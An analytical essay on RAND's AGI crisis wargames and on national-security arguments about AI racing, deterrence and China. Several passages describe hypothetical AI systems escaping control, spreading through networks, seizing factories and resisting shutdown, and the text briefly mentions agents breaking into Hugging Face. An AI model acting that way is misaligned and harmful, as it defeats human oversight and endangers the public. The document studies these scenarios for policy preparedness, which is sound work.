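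RAND calls these exercises "Day After AGI". When it published the first report on them in October 2025, Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. That is about 13 people in each two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations.

### How a session works

Ten to sixteen people, none of whom need to prepare, play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Whoever plays the defense secretary is supposed to look after the Defense Department's interests but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held the job.

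In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The participants work out what the crisis means for the United States, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis has developed further, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider the advice they gave in the first turn. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world with politics and vulnerabilities much like today's.

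Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for officials to settle everything in advance. So they study which questions officials ask in a crisis, which capabilities officials find they lack, and which "playbooks", or ready-made plans, officials wish they had. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises were not designed to test how professional training affects judgment, so what they reveal about that is incidental.

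### Robot Insurgency, first turn

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

In the scenario, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government cannot say who is responsible.

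All four groups tried to identify the culprit. Smith and colleagues listed the judgments on which the participants' advice depended and headed the first one "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" The report does not name Russia, Iran or North Korea as suspects, though all three appear beside China in the intelligence agencies' annual assessment. The heading is the researchers' summary of the discussion and may not match what any participant said.

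The answer mattered because participants wanted something different from China in each case.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

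Participants thought the first and last of these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan and, in the same week, ask Chinese engineers to help contain a program loose on both countries' networks. Even preparing to mobilize could ruin the chance of cooperation, because Beijing would see the ships move before Washington had explained why.

It was reasonable to ask about China. Hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into American networks many times, while no AI agent had ever escaped and killed 26 people. But the briefing contained a clue that pointed away from China, which was that similar attacks were happening all over the world. Suppose an analyst starts by giving China a 60% chance of being responsible, terrorists 35% and a rogue AI agent 5%. She then asks how likely each would be to cause attacks worldwide, and decides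 on 10% for China, 20% for terrorists and 90% for the agent, which would spread wherever it could. Multiplying each pair of figures and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100% gives:

| Suspect | Before the clue | Chance of worldwide attacks | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| Terrorists | 35% | 20% | 40% |
| Rogue AI agent | 5% | 90% | 26% |

These invented figures show the position a careful analyst could be in. China is still a serious suspect, the AI agent has gone from barely considered to a one-in-four possibility, and no suspect has a probability above 50%. A response aimed at the most likely suspect would target the wrong one 60% of the time.

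Participants found a partial way around this by looking for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible and whatever they intended. These included stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centers that might be compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. Despite the name, isolating a data center would do harm, because it would take down the hospitals and banks that use it. Participants recognized this and asked which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything. They also doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown on that scale.

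According to Smith and colleagues, participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would instead incline them toward more aggressive responses and toward prevention, even if the prevention was itself disruptive. This worst-case assessment works well enough for a water system, where a false alarm means a few days without water. But an aggressive response against a suspect who has a one-in-three chance of being guilty could start a war over something the suspect didn't do.

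### Robot Insurgency, second turn

A week later in the story, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

In all four runs, participants now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, opened before a crisis so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger. They still saw China as a rival, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. A government can pursue both cooperation and deterrence, but moving forces to deter China will make the back channel harder to use.

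This suggests that people with this background can recognize a danger without an enemy state behind it. They revised their view of China in response to evidence in less than two hours. But the evidence was unusually clear, because an expert told them the answer. After a week investigating a real attack, investigators would more likely report that they had moderate confidence that an AI agent was responsible and could not rule out Chinese involvement. It is harder to guess how participants would have responded to that report.

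A real attack could also have a mixed cause. A Chinese laboratory might have built the agents and lost control of them, or a hacker working for a government might have released them without expecting them to spread. The participants saw part of this problem and wanted ways to find out who had made or owned an AI agent and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If the agents came from Shanghai by accident, the United States would have a grievance against China but would also urgently need its help. An official who assumed that agents from China meant an attack by China would pursue the grievance without seeking that help.

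Participants then asked for an analysis of what might motivate a rogue AI agent, so that they could communicate with it. Smith and colleagues record this request under the heading "psychological analysis". Participants also wanted ways to counterattack, and suggested options ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted rules of engagement, the instructions on when and how armed forces may use force, for an opponent that operates on computer networks.

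Officials ask for all of these things when they face a foreign enemy. The hazard in the exercise had no enemy behind it, so participants treated the hazard itself as the enemy. This makes sense if the agents pursue goals, because a defender who learns that they are collecting computing power can guess which data center they will target next. It makes less sense if the damage comes from a fault. A program that sends bad commands to a power grid because of a coding error has no psychology to study, and an electromagnetic pulse would only make the blackout bigger. The capabilities rule would have helped participants more here, because an analyst who follows it starts with what the agents can reach. Participants did ask for part of this too, when they requested a team that could capture copies of the AI model and study them quickly.

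In every run, at least some participants also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan for keeping research going during an attack. They saw a disaster caused by AI as a reason to develop more of it. They may be right if only AI can find and patch flaws as fast as the agents exploit them.

### A Chinese program to build AGI

Participants in Robot Insurgency could discover that China was innocent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants were instead told China's intentions. They learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked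 the government for direct support.

The scenario therefore gave participants evidence of a Chinese program to build AGI. A congressional commission had cited no such program in November 2024, when it proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The sum in the scenario is less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. Participants said they needed to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable were true, and they wanted the same check on the American company's claim.

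Participants made many suggestions that would have pleased the AI industry. They often advocated investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Views on this question also affected how seriously participants considered steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. They therefore did consider the security dilemma, at least as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of winning.

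Participants who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up the United States. Those who stressed safety recommended steps that might give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

A calculation shows why the weighing could matter so much. Suppose that speeding up American AI would cut the chance of falling behind China from 50% to 20%, but raise the chance of a disaster with the technology from 2% to 5%. Let F be the harm of falling behind and D the harm of the disaster. Speeding up reduces the total expected harm if:

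0.30 × F > 0.03 × D

This holds as long as the disaster is less than ten times as bad as falling behind. Two participants could agree on all four probabilities and still give opposite advice, because one thinks the disaster would be five times as bad and the other a hundred times. Better intelligence about China would not resolve their disagreement. An analyst who used Singer's expression, which gives accidents no weight, would recommend speeding up no matter how bad the disaster would be.

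Some participants evidently didn't reason that way, which further suggests that not everyone has these habits. Predd and colleagues don't say in their summary how many participants were on each side. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a participant who already wanted to beat China could have played down the danger to humanity to justify that goal.

Players brought up China even in games about jobs. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines 26 games about economic disruption. Players saw what the researchers call an "unresolvable tension" between adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which could set the country back economically and geopolitically. The players included business and civil-society leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia as well as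 former officials, so the training of intelligence analysts can't be the only reason China came up.

### Cyber Surprise

Participants were most willing to escalate in a scenario called Cyber Surprise, judging by a newsletter's summary of the results, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. RAND held six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system named LING MAO that can analyze, write and repair software. American spies have long had secret access to Chinese networks through flaws in Chinese software, and they start to lose that access as LING MAO repairs the flaws.

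Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone networks. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens chip production. The evidence points toward Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese state could be responsible, the AI system could have gone beyond its operators' control, or a third party could be exploiting the confusion.

Many participants argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks while it lasted, and some raised the possibility of stealing the system. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". If the United States had 100 ways into Chinese networks and LING MAO closed a fifth of the remaining ones each day, 21 would be left after a week. Attribution took a week in Robot Insurgency, and an official who waited that long to find out who was behind the attacks would lose nearly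 four-fifths of this access. With less time to decide, she would have to rely more on what she already believed about China.

The scenario began with a defensive move by China. It was fixing flaws in its own software, as any government would like to do, and American officials felt less safe because they had been relying on those flaws. This is an almost pure case of the security dilemma. China would have had trouble reassuring the Americans, since no state would promise to leave some flaws open for foreign spies.

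Sabotage is also a poor response under two of the three explanations. If a third party launched the attacks, damaging LING MAO would hit the wrong target and give China a reason to retaliate. If LING MAO was out of control, China's engineers would need working tools and a period of calm to contain it, and stealing the system could bring a dangerous copy to the United States. Participants knew they were guessing, and complained that they lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO and about how far comparable American systems had come.

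RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which combines 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026, includes Cyber Surprise as a scenario about loss of control. The newsletter's account is mostly about China, however, and a secondhand summary doesn't show whether the participants or the writer chose that emphasis. RAND has since built a separate game, Breakwater, about whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to win the race. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) is about that game.

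### When the script names someone else

The scenarios in which China is not the main suspect help show how much of the talk about China came from the participants rather than the script.

The Viral Uplift exercise is about the misuse of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

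Participants disagreed over whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also discussed whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular people and groups who might misuse them. This is close to the distinction between a risk from the technology and a threat from a rival, and the better choice depends on how widely the danger is spread. If five known groups each have a 10% chance of attempting an attack, and 1,000 unknown individuals each have a 0.1% chance, the average number of attempts is 0.5 from the groups and 1 from the individuals. Perfect surveillance of the five groups would remove a third of the expected attempts. A restriction on AI models that stopped half of the attempts from both sources would remove more, and nobody would have to identify the attackers. Surveillance becomes more useful by comparison if the most capable attackers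 are states, which can train their own models.

The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These measures help against a virus whether it comes from a hostile laboratory, a terrorist or a graduate student's mistake, so they are the kind of no-regret measures the Robot Insurgency groups had looked for.

In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), by contrast, the designers made China the attacker from the start. Chinese propagandists exploit Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Public worry about AI is treated here as a weakness that a rival can use, and an official who thinks this way might come to regard an honest critic of AI as someone spreading Chinese propaganda. But RAND also recommends that AI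 companies make credible safety commitments, reasoning that people who have grounds to trust the technology are harder to turn against it. Although this recommendation came from a concern about China, it would also reduce the risk from AI itself.

RAND has used the same format with officials outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government had funded the model's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

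The main topics were quite different from those in the American exercises. Officials argued over when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis and how to act against a company the state had publicly backed. They worried that they had only the developer's word for how dangerous the model was. On foreign policy, they discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

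The difference in scripts alone could explain why the Europeans focused on the technology and the Americans on China. The European script included criminals but no Chinese suspect, and American officials given that script might have talked about FlowGPT in the same way.

### How far to trust the results

The main problem with all of this evidence is that the exercises were scripted. Even in Robot Insurgency, where participants supposedly started with no culprit, the researchers' summary of the first turn describes a government considering military options against "implicated state actors" and ways to contain AI agents. Participants had therefore been given both kinds of suspect before anyone spoke. They also chose among courses of action that RAND had prepared, and someone who is handed a military option will probably discuss it. Playing a role also affects what people ask. A schoolteacher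 playing the secretary of defense would also ask whether China was involved, because she would expect a secretary of defense to ask that.

RAND had no control group of comparable people without a security background who went through the same crisis. Smith and colleagues also give few counts, and usually write "participants", "many participants" or "participants in all exercises". Even the last phrase, which sounds strongest, could describe a point raised by only four people out of 50, one in each of four sessions. Notetakers also recorded needs that a discussion only implied, so some findings include their interpretation. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result for accuracy.

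The 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency runs were not a representative sample of national security professionals. Of these, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations, and 17 were current or former government officials. RAND's researchers chose many of them for their interest in AI, and people with that interest may take a rogue agent more seriously than their colleagues would.

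The mix of analysts and officials varied between sessions, which allows a rough check. The third session had 11 analysts and one official, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. Smith and colleagues report the search for a culprit and the call to work with Beijing in every session, so the analysts alone cannot have produced either finding. The similarity between such different groups suggests that the script influenced participants more than their careers did, or that officials and analysts share the same habits. The report has no session-level results that would help decide between these explanations.

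Some of the money came from donors who worry about AI. The Robot Insurgency report lists Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. RAND says that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. But donors' interests can still affect which scenarios a research center writes, and Robot Insurgency says that it deliberately leaned toward loss of control. This might explain why the culprit was an AI agent, but it cannot explain why participants asked about China first, since a donor worried about rogue AI would have little reason to want that.

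Despite these weaknesses, the exercises can refute a claim that something never happens, because that takes only one good counterexample. They show that people with national security careers can recognize an AI system as the source of a disaster and advise working with China to contain it. Some can also rank danger to humanity above falling behind China, even with an intelligence report about a Chinese AGI program in front of them. RAND analysts have reasoned this way in their own essays on AGI. The exercises don't show how often such people would suspect AI if no briefer had mentioned it, or whether they would suspect it less often than anyone else.

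RAND plans to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving participants a fast way to attribute the attack, which would at least allow comparisons between versions. To isolate the effect of professional habit, researchers would need two groups matched for seniority and knowledge of AI, one from national security and one from a field such as aviation safety or public health, where people investigate disasters that nobody intended. The researchers would randomly assign each person one of three briefings on the same attack: one that names no suspect, one that names China, and one that names a faulty AI system. Before any discussion, participants would work alone, in their own professional roles, to write down a probability for each cause and a recommended response. Researchers would measure the effect of habit by comparing the two professions' answers to the briefing without a suspect,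 and the effect of the script by comparing answers across briefings.

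## Analysts who apply the habits to AI itself

The participants in RAND's exercises responded to dangers that other people had written, but analysts who publish under their own names choose which dangers to write about. Since 2025, several analysts with careers in national security have used the field's familiar habits to argue that AI could badly harm the United States whatever China does. Their work suggests that these habits don't lead analysts straight to China.

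### Five hard problems

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, then head of the RAND division that studies global and emerging risks, testified before the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd a month earlier. The first two columns below follow his list of five problems. The third column, which is not from his testimony, sorts them by where the danger comes from.

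| Problem | What could go wrong | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to strike back | A rival |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what wins wars, for example by favoring those who hide over those who search | Mostly a rival |
| Empowered nonexperts | A model acts as a "malicious mentor" to someone who wants to build a dangerous weapon | The technology (misuse) |
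| Artificial entities | A system escapes, acts on its own and resists shutdown | The technology (loss of control) |
| Instability | Fear of falling behind leads to a war | The race between rivals |

China is the obvious adversary in only two of the five rows. The fourth row also stretches Abbot Smith's definition of a capability, which covered only foreign nations and organizations, to include a machine. Mitre described an AGI that might become "an independent actor on the global stage".

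Instability is harder to classify. Mitre told the senators that a country's decision to act would depend on its beliefs about a rival's progress and intentions, as well as on the rival's actual capabilities. Part of the danger therefore comes from countries' estimates of each other, including those that American analysts write.

In his spoken remarks, Mitre advised the government to learn what the technology can do, to look for military uses, including paths to a wonder weapon, and to prepare for contingencies. He gave two examples of contingencies, a loss of control and a Chinese lead, without ranking them. But an American search for a wonder weapon would alarm Beijing, so his second piece of advice could worsen the instability he had just described. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of remarks he made later that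 spring, he stressed the general problem that progress on one of the risks could make another worse.

### What "the worst" means

Matan Chorev, who now holds Mitre's former post, was previously principal deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. In July 2025, he and Predd published an essay whose title sounds like pure worst-case assessment.

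Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, begin by observing that national security leaders seldom get to choose what to worry about. The attacks of September 11, 2001, reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in Arab countries drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it. Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, but Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the event but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

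They argue that AI could cause more disruption than any of these, and that nobody can know how it will develop. Even officials who doubt the technology's prospects should therefore prepare now for crises that might arrive within the decade, and decide in advance how to handle the tradeoffs.

Assuming the worst in this sense means deciding beforehand what to do if it happens. American estimators during the missile gap encouraged something very different, which was acting as though the worst had already happened. A plan kept in reserve takes some staff time to prepare and doesn't alarm anyone. The text is also milder than its title, since Chorev and Predd ask policymakers to weigh rival AI strategies with "humility and caution".

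They don't single out one disaster as the worst. Their opening mentions the race between American and Chinese companies, lost jobs and a pandemic engineered with AI. But their historical examples are a reason not to single out China in advance, because each crisis arose in an area the president had hoped to stop watching. They want steps that "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", but don't acknowledge in that phrase that the two aims may conflict.

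Other Washington analysts have used similar reasoning. CNAS (2025) wrote in December that nobody knows whether people could control AGI or survive its arrival, and urged policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government had commissioned, are more specific. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predicted a deadly AI accident. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million of them die. They expect such a disaster to push the American and Chinese presidents into an emergency deal to pause AI development, and they want enforcement tools ready because no existing technology could confirm that China had stopped. The brothers ran a startup before they turned to AI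 risk, so their case shows less about the effect of professional training than Mitre's or Chorev's does.

The RAND work is good evidence that the habits allow an analyst to see AI as the danger, but none of this shows how common that view is. The RAND authors are a small circle. Predd co-wrote both the five problems and the Chorev essay, and he helped run the crisis exercises. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that current and former White House insiders considered losing America's lead over China a bigger danger than a runaway system. Some analysts hold both concerns. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for safety regulation at home together with the largest possible lead over China.

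### A threat to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to apply Cold War reasoning to AI. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang founded Scale AI, a company with defense contracts. In January 2025, according to Transformer, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, published two months later, argued that an American attempt to win outright would probably end in extreme escalation.

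The paper is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument below takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

1. The United States gets close to superintelligence, perhaps by letting AI systems design their own successors.
2. If the Americans keep control of the result, they could dictate terms to China or disarm it.
3. If the Americans lose control, the system endangers everyone, including China.
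4. China's survival is at risk either way, so it has reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome to expect.
5. China can act in stages, beginning with spying and cyberattacks on the project and ending, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centers.
6. The Americans can foresee this, so they don't make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The nuclear doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging the project before anyone finishes it. They believe something like MAIM already exists and want governments to make it more stable.

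Rival dominance and loss of control enter the same calculation at steps 2 and 3. If *c* is the chance that the leader keeps control, then:

Rival's expected loss = *c* × (loss from domination) + (1 − *c*) × (loss from a runaway system)

If Beijing scores American domination and a runaway system both at 100, its expected loss is 100 whether *c*, the chance that the Americans keep control, is 10% or 90%. Better American safety engineering then does nothing to reassure it. But if Beijing scores domination at only 40, its expected loss falls from 94 when *c* is 10% to 46 when *c* is 90%. American safety work would then matter a great deal to Beijing, and so would any American promise that made domination look less terrible.

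The argument is therefore strongest if the rival regards being dominated as nearly as bad as extinction. A government might well think so, because it would lose power in both cases. But Chinese analysts who reasoned this way would be applying the capabilities rule again, setting American intent at 1 instead of estimating what the Americans meant to do with their advantage.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied effort to wreck Nazi Germany's atomic research as precedents for sabotage. Unlike the United States and China, neither target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise showed that American officials can also think like the saboteur.

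*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes how a race changes the risks leaders will accept. Some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", and an official with the same attitude could accept a high chance of losing control of an AI system to avoid a Chinese victory. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put the acceptable chance at about three in a million.

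*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to fight. Supporters of a race can avoid this conclusion by lowering their estimate of the advantage, but that also weakens their case for racing.

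### Detection and escalation

Threats of sabotage can deter an AI project only if rivals know it exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable standoff would require both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Visibility may be the easier requirement to meet. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal a secret project. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to foreign spies, despite wartime secrecy.

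But that only shows that a rival could find the building. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the arguments on both sides and asks the harder question of whether the rival would understand what was going on inside. He notes that espionage reveals current work better than the effects of an unprecedented technology, and that an algorithmic breakthrough could come without warning. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. China could watch the data center for years and still draw the wrong conclusion, much as American analysts in the 1960s counted Soviet missiles accurately but misjudged what would come next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that progress in chips and algorithms will probably make any such standoff temporary.

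Another difficulty is that no particular moment calls for an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company can add chips to a data center every month without ever crossing an obvious line. Delaney replies that vague threats can still work. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, so it is more careful. A small cyberattack could also show the Americans where the limit is while there is still time for talks.

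He concludes that the logic leads to some strange advice. Anyone who wanted MAIM to succeed should build data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and should not protect them with the highest level of security, so that rivals can see in. Weaker security would be a serious risk, because a criminal group could use the same openings to steal the model. Easing Mitre's fifth problem this way would therefore worsen the third.

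The objection about escalation is more serious. Data centers that train AI may also serve banks and armed forces, so an attack meant as a warning could look like the start of a war. AI Frontiers suggests that Chinese leaders might expect a limited strike to stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, and they might be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM prevents escalation only if the main governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. It also gives the best reply, that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation too. The choice between MAIM and such a race then depends on which raises the risk more, and nobody has good evidence on that.

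Some critics doubt that the rival has a motive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes the deterrence paper for not explaining precisely how superintelligence would upset the balance of power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, takes up the same question. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks AGI is unlikely to allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its command systems off the internet. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons can survive losing the AI race.

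Karl Mueller, another contributor, answers that leaders act on what they believe. A government that fears a disarming strike could attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Worst-case assessment of a rival's AI could therefore lead to an attack on its data centers, a new danger compared with the missile gap, when exaggerated estimates led to calls for more missiles.

Delaney put numbers on the whole chain. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the Americans would then back down:

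0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These figures are one person's judgments, and the product is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The same figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the Americans do not back down, which the headline figure does not show. Some of those cases would be fairly harmless, with American companies moving their computers underground and carrying on, but others could start a war between nuclear powers.

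### Two dangers in one calculation

All of these proposals involve more than one possible disaster, which the usual form of worst-case assessment is not built to handle. Suppose a government can develop AI at a steady pace or speed up. The figures here are invented. Speeding up cuts the chance of a disaster caused by a rival from 5% to 3%, because the country is less likely to fall behind. But it raises the chance of a disastrous accident from 2% to 5%, because there is less time for testing. If the two disasters are equally bad and only one of them can happen, the totals are:

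- steady pace: 5% + 2% = 7%
- faster: 3% + 5% = 8%

Speeding up makes the country slightly less safe. (If the disasters were independent, so that both could happen, the chance of at least one would be 6.9% at a steady pace and about 7.9% at the faster one.)

If developing AI faster lowers the risk from China from 5% to 3% but raises the risk of an accident from 2% to 5%, an analyst who covers China will recommend speed and an expert on accidents will recommend caution. Both are calculating correctly, but a president who hears only one of them won't learn that reducing one risk increases the other. The cost rule for a single hazard doesn't help here, because the precaution itself adds a danger.

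The answer changes easily with the inputs. Each row of the table changes one thing in the original example. The last row measures expected harm, counting the accident as 1 and the disaster through a rival as 2.

| Change to the example | Steady pace | Faster | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | Steady |
| Speeding up cuts the rival risk to 1% | 7% | 6% | Faster |
| Safety research halves both accident figures | 6% | 5.5% | Faster |
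| The rival speeds up too, so its risk stays at 5% | 7% | 10% | Steady |
| The disaster through a rival is twice as bad | 0.12 | 0.11 | Faster |

In the third row, research on preventing accidents makes moving fast more attractive, so someone who wants to beat China has a reason to fund it. That might surprise people on both sides of the argument. The fourth row is the security dilemma, in which the country takes on the extra accident risk and gains nothing. People who argue that a lead gives a country time for testing would also dispute the 5% accident figure.

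A government can also look for a measure that reduces one risk without raising the other. If better protection against theft lowered the rival risk from 5% to 4% and left the accident risk at 2%, the total would be 6%, lower than in either of the original options.

Real choices involve more than two hazards. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay that imagines several ways AI could go wrong, points out that limiting powerful models to governments and trusted companies reduces some dangers but makes it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Wide distribution has the opposite effects. An analyst who added a column for concentration of power to the table might reach a different conclusion.

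Jake Sullivan, who defended the "as large of a lead as possible" policy in 2022, has since moved toward planning for several futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with a co-author named Feldman and which Kritik Bakis reposted, warns against relying entirely on one prediction of how AI will develop. But he wants a strategy that secures the American advantage in each of those futures. This strategy allows for uncertainty about the technology but keeps the goal fixed, so it could still leave the risk of an accident out of the comparison.

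### Whether racing makes a country weaker

In the example, speeding up at least reduced the danger from the rival. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that speeding up may instead increase that danger.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in ordinary life, and a far stricter target for designers. He thought engineers should measure the risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. He did not think the arms race with the Soviet Union should set the limit, even though he worked during it and supported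 the use of atomic bombs against Japan.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and some AI safety organizations have taken over that decision. They cite a race with China and speculative dangers to human existence to justify putting AI into defense systems that would fail the older tests. Armed forces then depend on models that make mistakes and have weaknesses an enemy can exploit, so a country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of China could give China an advantage.

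This claim is narrower than the deterrence paper's and easier to check. It depends only on ordinary software failing in a war, not on superintelligence. Its weak point is the comparison with power stations, because opening a reactor two years late costs money, while an army that goes without a useful tool for two years may lose people. Starr himself noted that military organizations weigh risks on a different scale from the one democratic governments use for civilians. The argument is most convincing for systems where failure would do more harm than delay, such as those that control weapons or power grids.

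In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps directly disagree about the speed of AI development. Brundage says competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and expects the consequences to grow as the systems become more capable. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. But a government in a race is likely to give up openness first, and her argument is much weaker without it.

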